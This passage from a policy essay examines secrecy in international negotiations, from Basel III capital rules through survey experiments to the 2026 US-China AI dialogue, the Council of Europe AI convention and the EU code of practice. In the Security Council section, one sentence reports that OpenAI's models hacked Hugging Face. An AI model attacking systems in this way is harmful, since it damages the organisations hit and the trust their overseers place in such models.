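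Latham & Watkins' *Comments on the Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2024) counted 356 substantial comment letters, of which 347 opposed the proposal or raised serious concerns and only nine supported it. About 86% of the critical letters came from outside banking, including from pension funds, manufacturers and civil rights groups. The count exaggerates the opposition because it groups people who disliked a single clause with people who wanted to scrap the whole rule. It also leaves out most of those who would benefit from a safer banking system, because few people know they will lose their jobs in the next banking crisis.

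In September 2024, Barr announced a much milder plan that would raise capital requirements for the largest banks by 9% (*The Next Steps on Capital*, 2024). He cited the comments to explain many of the changes. For example, renewable energy companies had complained that the proposal quadrupled the risk weight on a common way of financing their projects. Barr's plan set the weight at 100%, because he considered these investments less risky than most shareholdings. At a capital ratio of 8%, that cuts the capital needed for a $100 million investment from $32 million to $8 million. Outsiders can check Barr's claim about risk, but nobody could check the Committee's reasons for changing its mind about models in 2000.

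Some of the retreat only removed requirements that American regulators had added to the Basel standard. The 2023 proposal set higher risk weights for mortgages than the standard did, and the 2024 plan lowered them to match it.

The agencies never formally issued Barr's plan. After President Trump took office in 2025, Michelle Bowman replaced Barr as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, and Travis Hill took charge of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Both had voted against the 2023 proposal. In March 2026 their two agencies and a third proposed new rules that would lower requirements.

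| Date | Stage | Change in common equity requirements |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Formal proposal | +16% overall, +19% for the largest banks |
| September 2024 | Barr's plan | +9% for the largest banks |
| March 2026 | New formal proposals | −2.4% for the largest banks, or −4.8% with changes to stress tests |
| December 2026 | Final rules | Awaiting a vote |

The 2026 figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) and cover a slightly different group of banks, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Barr, who was still a governor, said that a change to the extra charge on the largest banks would cut their requirements by 3.8% on its own. The rest of the package would therefore have raised them by about 1.4%.

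The Federal Reserve voted six to one on 30 September to approve changes to its stress tests, which estimate how much banks would lose in a severe recession (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The 4.8% figure assumed an earlier version of those changes. The vote on the main rules is due on 10 December 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

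The open comment process didn't stop banks from getting weaker rules. The 2023 proposal would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 19%. Barr's plan reduced that increase to 9%, and the 2026 proposals replaced it with a cut of about 2%, which is a better result than banks got from the Committee on Basel III. But the comments can explain only part of this, because the second change followed an election. Banks may have helped to bring about that change of policy, but they didn't do it through the comment process.

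The public record does make it easier to judge what happened. At the March 2026 meeting, Barr voted against all three proposals and counted more than 20 significant ways they were weaker than the Basel standard. Staff told him that the combined changes, including an earlier cut to a leverage requirement, would reduce required Tier 1 capital across the banking system by about $117 billion, but that the new rules would still be stricter overall than the Basel standard. Bowman pointed out that the biggest departure from that standard would raise requirements, because American banks would no longer be allowed to use their own models for credit risk. Large banks had privately won permission to use those models in 2000, and now even regulators who wanted to cut capital requirements were willing to withdraw it.

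## Does secrecy cost an agreement public support?

The Basel Committee's standards can spread around the world without any legislature voting on the Committee's text. Most treaties, however, have to win a vote somewhere, and voters may dislike an agreement for how governments made it as well as for what it contains. Negotiators who expect that reaction may write a different text.

### The same agreement, made two ways

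*Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* (Juhl and Hilpert, 2019) describes a July 2017 survey in which a representative panel of 2,575 people in Germany rated an imaginary agreement between the EU and Australia. Half read about a trade agreement that would probably help the German economy but that environmental groups feared might increase air pollution. The other half read about an environmental agreement, also with one likely benefit and one possible drawback.

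Within each half, a third of the respondents learned nothing about the talks. Another third read that the public had full access to every step and that all proposals went online immediately. The rest read that the public had no access and that the results went online only after the talks ended. Everyone then rated the agreement from 1 (very bad) to 6 (very good). The table shows the estimated share who gave it a 4 or better.

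| What respondents read about the talks | Trade agreement | Environmental agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 76% |
| Open | 56% | 76% |
| Closed | 36% | 57% |

Closed talks reduced public support for either agreement by about 20 percentage points compared with open ones. Juhl and Hilpert's main estimate is lower, at 16 points, because it compares closed talks with a mixture of the other two versions. The closed talks were the mildest form of secrecy, since the governments published the terms at the end.

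Openness raised support for the trade agreement but not for the environmental one. Juhl and Hilpert think the environmental agreement was already so popular that it had little room to gain. It's also possible that Germans, who had recently seen large protests against TTIP, assumed that trade talks were secret unless told otherwise.

Juhl and Hilpert argue that people rate a secret agreement lower because members of parliament and journalists had no chance to spot harmful clauses in time. Few citizens would read the drafts themselves, but many may rely on others to do so. This inference is reasonable, but it complicates the claim that the agreements were identical. Respondents knew only two likely effects of the agreement, so they could have imagined worse clauses in the secret version. The experiment therefore can't separate dislike of secrecy from suspicion of the text.

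### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick (2023) asked whether the reason a government gives for secrecy affects how the public reacts. She surveyed American adults about security and economic agreements and randomly varied the reason they read: that secrecy made success more likely, that it protected sensitive information, or that opponents at home or abroad would criticise the talks.

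Respondents generally disliked secret negotiations. They were more willing to accept them when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less willing when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

Immanuel Kant would have sorted the reasons in much the same way. In 1795 he proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that this test applies to the principle and not to each act, so it allows some secrets. The police can publicly defend surprise raids without announcing the date of each one. A government can likewise announce that it will keep the weaknesses of AI models secret. But it couldn't announce that it was hiding a deal to keep voters from objecting in time without prompting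 them to object.

But two of Myrick's reasons for secrecy, improving the chance of success and avoiding domestic criticism, are often the same, because secrecy often makes a deal more likely by sparing the negotiators criticism at home. A government can then give either reason, and it will naturally give the first. It could also cite sensitive information, which outsiders would find hard to dispute in talks about frontier AI. The public's preferences therefore don't do much to limit secrecy unless somebody independent can check the government's reason.

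### From a survey to a ratification vote

Neither experiment resembles a real fight over ratification, because a researcher told respondents about the secrecy in neutral language and no party leader told them what to make of it. In practice, the public learns about secrecy only if somebody draws attention to it. The Swedish political scientist Daniel Naurin distinguishes transparency, which means that information is available, from publicity, which means that a broad audience sees it (Naurin, in *Public deliberation — a contradiction in terms?*). A campaign can make closed talks notorious, and a government can publish every draft but get no credit because no newspaper reports it.

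Legislators who complain about secrecy may also have other reasons to oppose an agreement. When the New START nuclear treaty came before the Senate in 2010, Republicans demanded its negotiating record, including draft texts and notes of conversations between the delegations. Sceptics wanted to be sure that American negotiators hadn't secretly agreed to limit missile defences. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argued that releasing the record would delay approval, confuse the main issues and harm future diplomacy. Secrecy had given opponents a suspicion that was hard to disprove, but the Senate still approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

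Some people who want an agreement also worry that secrecy could cost it support. While the United States was negotiating a trade agreement with a classified draft, the political science website Good Authority reported that even supporters of free trade feared the secrecy was irritating senators and might make ratification less likely.

Secrecy sometimes reduces public support only after an agreement is announced. According to the Program on Negotiation's *The Pros and Cons of Back-Channel Negotiations*, back channels shield leaders only temporarily, and critics may attack an agreement more strongly if they think the process was unfair. Israelis and Palestinians both condemned their leaders for conceding too much in secret. Wanis-St. John concluded that back channels can bring early breakthroughs but work less well each time negotiators rely on them. A survey taken when an agreement is announced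 would not measure this later loss of trust, which could weaken the agreement or make the next one harder to reach.

### Does an audience make people argue better?

The German result fits an argument Jeremy Bentham made around 1790, that a legislature should debate in public, both to keep its members to their duty and to win the people's confidence and assent. But he favoured secrecy in elections, where publicity could expose a voter to pressure from "a particular interest opposed to the public interest". Publicity can expose negotiators to the same pressure, because the people who follow negotiations most closely often work for an organised interest.

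Alexis de Tocqueville worried about the pressure of the majority, which he thought could silence dissent more completely than a king could. The French National Assembly of 1789 had already shown how this might happen. Its radical members insisted on roll-call votes, and lists of those who opposed them circulated in Paris. This publicity frightened many delegates into speaking and voting against their convictions, which helped to defeat proposals to include a second chamber and an absolute royal veto in the constitution.

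John Stuart Mill shared Tocqueville's fear of public opinion but still wanted most people to vote openly. He thought having to defend an unpopular position in public forces people to find solid grounds for it. Even an ignorant audience could have this effect, because speakers have to decide beforehand what they'll say if challenged. Mill made an exception for places where powerful people could punish voters for their choices.

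Jon Elster's "civilising force of hypocrisy" can push EU ministers beyond purely selfish arguments. It keeps working after a speaker has found a more general reason, because he would look like an opportunist if he dropped that reason when it no longer suited him, and he may even come to believe it. For example, a government might oppose the inspection of data centres because its largest AI company does, but say in public that it is worried about users' privacy. If another government then proposes inspections that never touch users' data, the first will find it hard to refuse, and its insincere argument will have improved the agreement.

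Simone Chambers, another political theorist, accepted that an audience makes people defend their positions with reasons that others might share. But she warned that it also favours "plebiscitary" reasons, which are shallow or manipulative and chosen to please. The same government might say that it will never let foreign spies into its laboratories. That appeals to a general interest, as Elster would expect, but it gives the other side no basis for negotiating.

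Naurin (2007) tested Elster's idea on business lobbyists, who ought to have the most self-interest to hide. He obtained formerly confidential lobbying letters and interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about how they would act in different situations. Elster's idea implies that lobbyists should sound more public-spirited in public, but industry lobbyists stressed their own group's interests harder in public than in private. Behind closed doors, successful lobbyists mostly argued their case and used few threats or promises. In *Backstage behaviour?*, Naurin concluded that the results supported negotiation theory, which predicts that publicity makes people more rigid and selfish.

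Elster and the negotiation theorists disagree because they assume different audiences. Elster assumes that a public speaker addresses citizens, who expect to hear about the common good. Negotiation theorists assume that he addresses constituents, who want to know that he is fighting for them. A lobbyist in public is probably performing for the companies that pay him, while in private he has to persuade an official who needs a reason she can defend to others. Research on American activists found a similar pattern, in which people who talked about justice in private made more self-interested arguments in public.

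Naurin acknowledges that the letters he studied can't show what happens when the people talking must also reach an agreement, because a lobbyist meeting an official doesn't decide anything. Good arguments in private also don't guarantee a good text. Large banks, for example, won permission to use their own models in Basel II largely by persuasion.

Bentham described how Poland's Permanent Council, in the late eighteenth century, sometimes held an open vote and then a secret vote on the same question. A large gap between the two counts would suggest that some members had cast their open votes to please observers. Elster preferred that committees discuss a constitution in secret before a full assembly debated it in public. *Secret Government* (2021) goes further and argues that legislators should deliberate behind closed doors, but only if outsiders can hold them to account and the legislators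 are chosen in a particular way.

### Approval, trust and a say

People who call an agreement legitimate can mean three different things.

- **Support for the outcome:** people approve of what the text requires.
- **Trust in the procedure:** people believe that the negotiators made it fairly.
- **A say for those affected:** the people whom the agreement binds or harms had a real chance to influence it.

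A survey can measure the first two because both are opinions. Juhl and Hilpert measured support for the outcome and found that it depended partly on the procedure. The third is a fact about the negotiations, and survey respondents may not be the people who were left out of them.

The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 met in secret. James Madison later explained that they would have felt obliged to stick to any positions they had taken in public. Thomas Jefferson called the secrecy rule an "abominable" precedent. But the delegates published the text, and eleven states had ratified it by the end of July 1788, after a fierce public debate.

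One bargain in the US Constitution protected the slave trade from a federal ban until 1808. In return, delegates from the Deep South dropped their demand that shipping laws need a two-thirds majority in Congress. The deal exchanged concessions on two separate issues, but it harmed enslaved people, who had no say in Philadelphia or in the vote on ratification. Opening the convention to the public wouldn't have given them one, because the audience would have been mainly the same voters who later approved the text.

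An AI agreement could fail in a similar way. If the United States and China agreed to reserve the most capable models for companies in their own countries, most Americans and Chinese might approve, but people in other countries would have to live with the result. They could learn what was coming by watching live video of the talks, but they would have influence only if their governments took part or the negotiators had to answer their objections.

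### How fear of rejection changes the draft

Negotiators who expect opposition at home can make the text vaguer to get it ratified. Suppose that 35 of 100 legislators will vote only for compulsory inspections of data centres, 35 only for voluntary ones and 30 for neither. A text that clearly specified either kind would fail with 35 votes. A clause promising "appropriate access" could pass with 70 if each of the first two groups read it as the kind of inspection it wanted, but their disagreement would emerge once inspections began.

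This trick is easier when the drafts are secret, because they would show which meaning each government had proposed. It was therefore reasonable for senators to ask for the New START negotiating record, even if some of them mainly wanted to delay the treaty.

Negotiators can also give likely opponents some of what they want. The European Parliament has no formal role in writing the European Commission's negotiating instructions, but Juhl and Hilpert explain that its views still affect them because it votes on the finished agreement. Its rejection of ACTA made the threat of a no vote more believable. Two years of protests over investor tribunals led the EU and Canada to rewrite that part of their finished trade agreement in February 2016, replacing arbitrators picked for each case with a standing court. American presidents have more often left the treaty alone and won senators' votes by promising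 them new weapons, as Kreps and colleagues found.

Governments can avoid a ratification vote. Near the end of the Paris climate talks in December 2015, the American delegation noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. A binding duty would probably have needed the Senate's approval, which President Obama had little hope of getting. The conference changed the word to "should", and Obama joined the agreement without a vote. The United States has since left it twice. It also left the Iran nuclear deal, which Obama had likewise made without the Senate's approval, in less than three years.

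The Senate would have been just as hostile if the Paris talks had been public, so secrecy doesn't explain that change. Secrecy matters more when a vote is close. Suppose 60% of legislators would support an agreement after open talks, and closed talks would reduce support as much as they did among Juhl and Hilpert's respondents, leaving it at 40%. If dropping the inspection clause would win back 12 points, the negotiators could still get the agreement ratified with 52%, but without inspections. They may have needed privacy to agree on inspections in the first place, in which case they would have to give up what privacy had helped them gain.

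## What have governments agreed on AI in private talks?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither step needs a legislature's approval. Officials negotiated both in private, and each government's September statement on them is only three sentences long.

### From Beijing to New York

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. American and Chinese officials had already discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but issued no joint statement. Neither government's readout of the Beijing summit explicitly mentioned their competition over technology, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *What the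 Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

The public learned from leaks that the United States and China were planning a dialogue on AI. Reuters reported in July that it was coming, according to Asia Times (2026). In September, two people briefed on the discussions said it would take place mid-month. It would be the first official meeting between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*).

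US and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside tariffs when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in one sentence: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." A Chinese state radio report, 总台环球资讯广播's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), confirms that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

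Discussing AI alongside trade makes it easier to exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other. Looser American controls on advanced chips were among Xi's main requests that week. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises against such exchanges. It recommends regular contact between technical experts, with no concessions from either side, and separate talks on export controls. If Bessent and He did discuss loosening chip controls in exchange for safety measures, they hadn't reached a deal by November, when the United States tightened the controls three days before the leaders met again.

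### What Trump was saying in public

On 22 September, two days after Bessent's meeting in New York, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Hours later Xi stood next to him at the White House and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

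Late the next night the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel. On 29 September Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can share warnings about accidents without restricting any company. But Trump's public statements probably limited what his officials could put in writing. A president who has told his supporters that he wants no new guardrails will lose credibility with them if he signs a detailed set, but he risks little by agreeing to a channel that imposes no published duties. If so, the public statements made the text less detailed, and private talks let Bessent make an offer that Trump would have found awkward to make from the UN podium.

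Alternatively, Trump may have meant what he said, and Bessent may have offered as much as the president would accept in public or in private. An outsider can't tell from the speeches whether a refusal is sincere or posturing.

### Two accounts of the same agreements

China published the September results as a numbered list, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives in full. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the matching lines from the White House fact sheet. The table compares the two accounts, then compares American leaders' statements about the November meeting in Shenzhen with Xinhua's.

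| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: the dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | They "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| September: next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| September: the channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| September: terminology | Both sides will call AI "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
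| November: guardrails | Both leaders favour "minimum guardrails" | Not mentioned |
| November: military decisions | Both leaders agree that humans must be involved | Not mentioned |
| November: human control | Bessent had expected talks on keeping human judgment in command | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |

The September sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly worked out the wording together. The only real difference is the name for the technology. Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. Most researchers use the term only for a future system far more capable than people. Depending on the meaning, a channel for "SI incidents" could cover almost any AI accident or none that has happened so far. The Chinese text avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't use the new name.

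The September accounts also differed on trade. The White House announced that China planned to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, and that the two sides were working on American concerns about rare earths. China's list includes neither item.

The accounts of Shenzhen have much less in common. In *International AI Safety Dialogues*, the research group IAPS advises organisers of such meetings to keep who said what confidential but to consider publishing a readout afterwards, partly because a readout can create common knowledge. Each side then knows that the other shares its concerns, and knows that the other knows this too. A claim that only one government has published can't do this. If China's military later ignored the pledge on human involvement, Beijing could point out that its own account never mentioned such a pledge.

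### An alert channel without published rules

After the September summit, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The sentence that both governments published leaves out most of what an official would need to know to use it:

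- what counts as an incident, and how serious it has to be;
- which office in each country sends and receives alerts, and whether someone is there at night;
- how soon after discovering an incident a government must report it;
- what the alert must contain;
- what the other government must do next, such as reply, investigate or hold off from retaliating;
- whether AI companies have to tell their own government in time for it to warn the other.

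The channel's scope has changed. Bessent's proposal in New York covered incidents related to national security, while the September text refers to incidents of any kind. On 10 November, Bessent described a channel for "serious incidents", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Specialists have suggested ways to fill some of these gaps. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel that carries only technical information. It would cover dangers both countries share, including malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by people who don't work for either state. Officials would also use it for routine exchanges, so that it would work in an emergency. Incidents that clearly came from a hostile government would go through other channels.

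Cases are hardest when nobody knows whether a government was responsible. Just before the New York talks, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. The US or Chinese government could then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)).

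An invented example shows why the missing rules matter in such a case. Suppose that nine out of ten intrusions by Chinese AI systems into American military networks are accidents, and the tenth is an attack. Without a channel, an American officer who detects an intrusion should put the chance of an attack at 10%. Now suppose that China uses a channel to report 80% of its accidents within the hour and never reports an attack. Out of 100 intrusions, China would report 72 accidents, leaving 18 accidents and 10 attacks unreported. An unreported intrusion would then have a 10 in 28 chance of being an attack, or about 36%.

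With the channel, the officer becomes less suspicious in 72 cases but more than three times as suspicious in the other 28. If the two governments disagree about which accidents to report, she may take the other side's silence about an accident as evidence of an attack. A government could also report an attack as an accident, so warnings would be less useful if the other side couldn't check them.

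The two governments could have settled all this in secret. The officer only needs her own side to know the rules. But people outside the talks can't distinguish secret rules from no rules, so they can't judge how useful the channel is.

### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the new dialogue and the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but hadn't gone into what this meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and wouldn't allow it.

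An undefined minimum in an agreement requires almost nothing of either country, because any safeguard that either already has could satisfy it. The Department of Justice, which Trump had called America's guardrail in September, could also satisfy it.

The pledge on military decisions is more substantial, but Bessent described it in several ways in one television interview on 20 November, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

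These versions would have very different effects. Suppose a general orders an attack and an AI system then picks 500 targets. If humans must be involved in every military decision, someone has to take part 501 times. If a human only has to be involved in launching a major operation, the general's order is enough, and the system can choose all 500 targets alone. None of the versions defines "involved", which could mean choosing, approving or just being able to intervene.

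Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the leaders. The article did not mention military decisions, guardrails, the incident channel or the testing of models.

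In November 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower but firmer pledge that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their summaries. The 2026 pledge covers far more weapons, but only American officials have described it. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. If the leaders made it orally, the Case-Zablocki Act may not require American officials to write it down or send it to Congress.

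### The Security Council's open session

On 23 September, between the New York talks and the Washington summit, the UN Security Council discussed AI in public. The table shows the main positions Roytburg reports.

| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, then a global alert system |
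| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Fast, shared reporting of incidents; his company had slowed its development before and would do so again |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI scientist | AI that "demonstrably remains under our control" |
| Pakistan's foreign minister | Keep human judgment in control, but don't use safety as a reason to deny countries technology |
| Clement Delangue, Hugging Face | The greater danger is that a few companies and countries control AI; open models keep companies safer |

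Only Pakistan's minister represented a government with a vote on the Council. A binding resolution was never likely, because the United States could veto it and Trump had rejected international control of AI the day before. The session's value was in the arguments it put on record.

Some of those arguments were about who would gain from safety rules. Pakistan objected to American export controls on chips. In July it had helped China found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 member countries and no major Western democracies. Delangue complained about the safeguards on closed American models. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer, and the safeguards blocked his staff when they tried to defend it with closed models. They used an open Chinese model instead. Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing and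 verification requirements that Amodei and Altman favour.

Bessent proposed incident alerts in private talks in New York, where neither Pakistan nor Hugging Face had a seat. Amodei's public plan went much further, as it included a ban, verification and every willing country, but within a week of Bessent's offer two governments had agreed to set up a channel. The private talks did better at reaching a deal, while the public session gave third parties a chance to object. This isn't a fair test of secrecy, because two governments can agree on a warning line more easily than the whole Security Council can agree on inspections, wherever they meet.

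### A treaty with public drafts and a closed drafting group

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Unlike the US-China understandings, this treaty is legally binding on countries that ratify it. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't set limits for frontier models. Its negotiators combined openness and secrecy in an unusual way.

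Civil society groups took part as observers when a Council of Europe committee began work on its AI treaty in 2022. In January 2023 the news site Euractiv reported that governments had moved the drafting to a smaller group, open only to countries that might join the treaty. The United States had asked for this because it didn't want outsiders to see its negotiating positions. The observers could still attend the committee's full meetings and send comments, and the Council published several drafts during the talks. This let outsiders follow changes to the text, but they often had to rely on leaks to learn who had made them.

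One of the two main disputes was whether the treaty should bind private companies. An early draft covered both public and private organisations, but the United States wanted to limit the obligations to the public sector. The final text requires each country to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a country must address the risks, but it can either apply the treaty's rules or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

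If a ministry and a supermarket use the same software to select job applicants, the convention's rules cover the ministry in every member country but cover the supermarket only where the government has decided they should. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, so this choice largely determines how much the treaty matters for those models.

The other question was national security. The convention doesn't require a country to apply its rules to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. It leaves out national defence altogether. It also mostly exempts research on systems that aren't yet in use.

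Governments shut the groups most opposed to these exceptions out of the drafting room, and the exceptions then went into the treaty, which critics of closed talks could see as a clear case of harm. But the groups could read the drafts, and they campaigned openly but unsuccessfully for rules that covered companies and against a blanket exemption for national security.

More likely, other governments accepted the exceptions because they wanted the United States to join. In the landmine talks, governments refused American requests for exceptions, and the United States didn't sign. In the AI talks they accepted them, and the United States signed in September 2024, although a signature doesn't bind a country until it ratifies. Closing the drafting group mainly spared governments from defending each exception in front of their critics. That might have changed a few words, but it probably didn't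 decide the outcome.

### Why are the texts so thin?

Secrecy alone can't explain why the US-China texts on AI contain so little, because the same governments wrote more specific terms on trade at the same summits. Bessent and He led the talks on both subjects. In September the two governments announced an arrangement for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and extended their trade truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The tariff cuts still weren't final in November, but the trade terms included amounts and dates, while the AI terms had little beyond the month of the next meeting. Secrecy may still be part of the reason, since leaders who meet in private can announce success without showing that they agreed on anything.

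Other evidence also suggests that the two governments have little common ground. According to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem. Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were using. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared Beijing was pulling ahead.

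Both governments are also building separate groups of partners. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, in Chinese). After the meeting, analysts told CNA that the new American chip restrictions were among the threats to the détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

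The two governments' lack of common ground explains why they have set no limits on models, but it doesn't explain well why the alert channel is empty. Both would benefit from not mistaking an accident for an attack, and deciding who answers calls on the channel wouldn't give either an advantage in chips.

For the channel, it is easier to believe that the talks are at an early stage. Officials first discussed it in September, and Brookings expects red lines and restrictions on releasing models only after gradual confidence-building. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Trade negotiators had been meeting for much longer, which may be partly why they could agree on numbers.

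But longer talks don't always produce more detailed agreements. The Council of Europe's negotiators worked for more than two years, and their treaty became weaker on private companies. The United States and China met in Geneva in 2024, but that meeting had produced little by the time they began talks again.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If the early-stage explanation is right, officials should soon be able to announce which offices run the channel and that they have tested it, without revealing any alerts. If they still can't after another year of summits, either the two governments disagree about more than chips or they created the channel mainly to have something to announce.

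## What happens when AI companies help write the rules?

The European Union has published rules for how companies should report AI incidents, while the United States and China have published none for reporting incidents to each other. Under the EU's rules, a developer should tell the EU within two days if its frontier model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within ten days if the model has contributed to someone's death. These deadlines are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that AI companies helped shape. Three public drafts preceded the final version of July 2025, so outsiders can see how the text changed.

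### How the EU drafted its code

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that come from those models' capabilities. The Act leaves most of the details to the code of practice, and a company can follow the code to show that it is obeying the Act.

Drafting began in September 2024. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to chair four working groups and write the text. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment during the groups' meetings or in writing within two weeks, as the European Commission explains. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025).

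Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission said it invited them because they were the "main addressees" of the code, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants.

The Basel Committee had also published drafts while large banks lobbied it in private. But the Commission announced its workshops, so nobody had to infer from a draft that the companies had been talking to the people writing it. The Commission also gave other groups their own meetings.

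### What changed from draft to draft

The table follows two of the code's safety duties through the drafting.

| Duty | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Required unless the model is safe enough | Required, with two exceptions |
| Risks that every developer must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Four, with discrimination optional | The same four, plus a search for others |

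The final code made the duty to let outsiders test models more precise. A company can skip outside testing if its new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant capability tests, so the exception should cover smaller versions of a model but not a more powerful successor.

The other exception applies when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. This exception is easier to abuse because the company runs the search and judges who is qualified. However, a company that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe to release.

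The list of compulsory risks became shorter. By March 2025 the drafters had moved large-scale discrimination to a list that companies only had to consider, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that month. Four compulsory risks remain in the final code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but lets them decide which ones they have found.

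One of those members, Brando Benifei, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that model providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He could fight for those provisions before the text was final only because he had seen the March draft.

There was also a reasonable argument for moving discrimination, even if the change suited the industry. The Act defines systemic risks as ones specific to the most capable models, and a cheap, simple model can also discriminate against job applicants.

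The first draft also listed AI systems that automate AI research as a separate risk, but this was later merged into loss of control. By the end of 2026, it was one of the dangers leading developers worried about most, so a separate entry would have been useful.

### Did the developers have privileged access?

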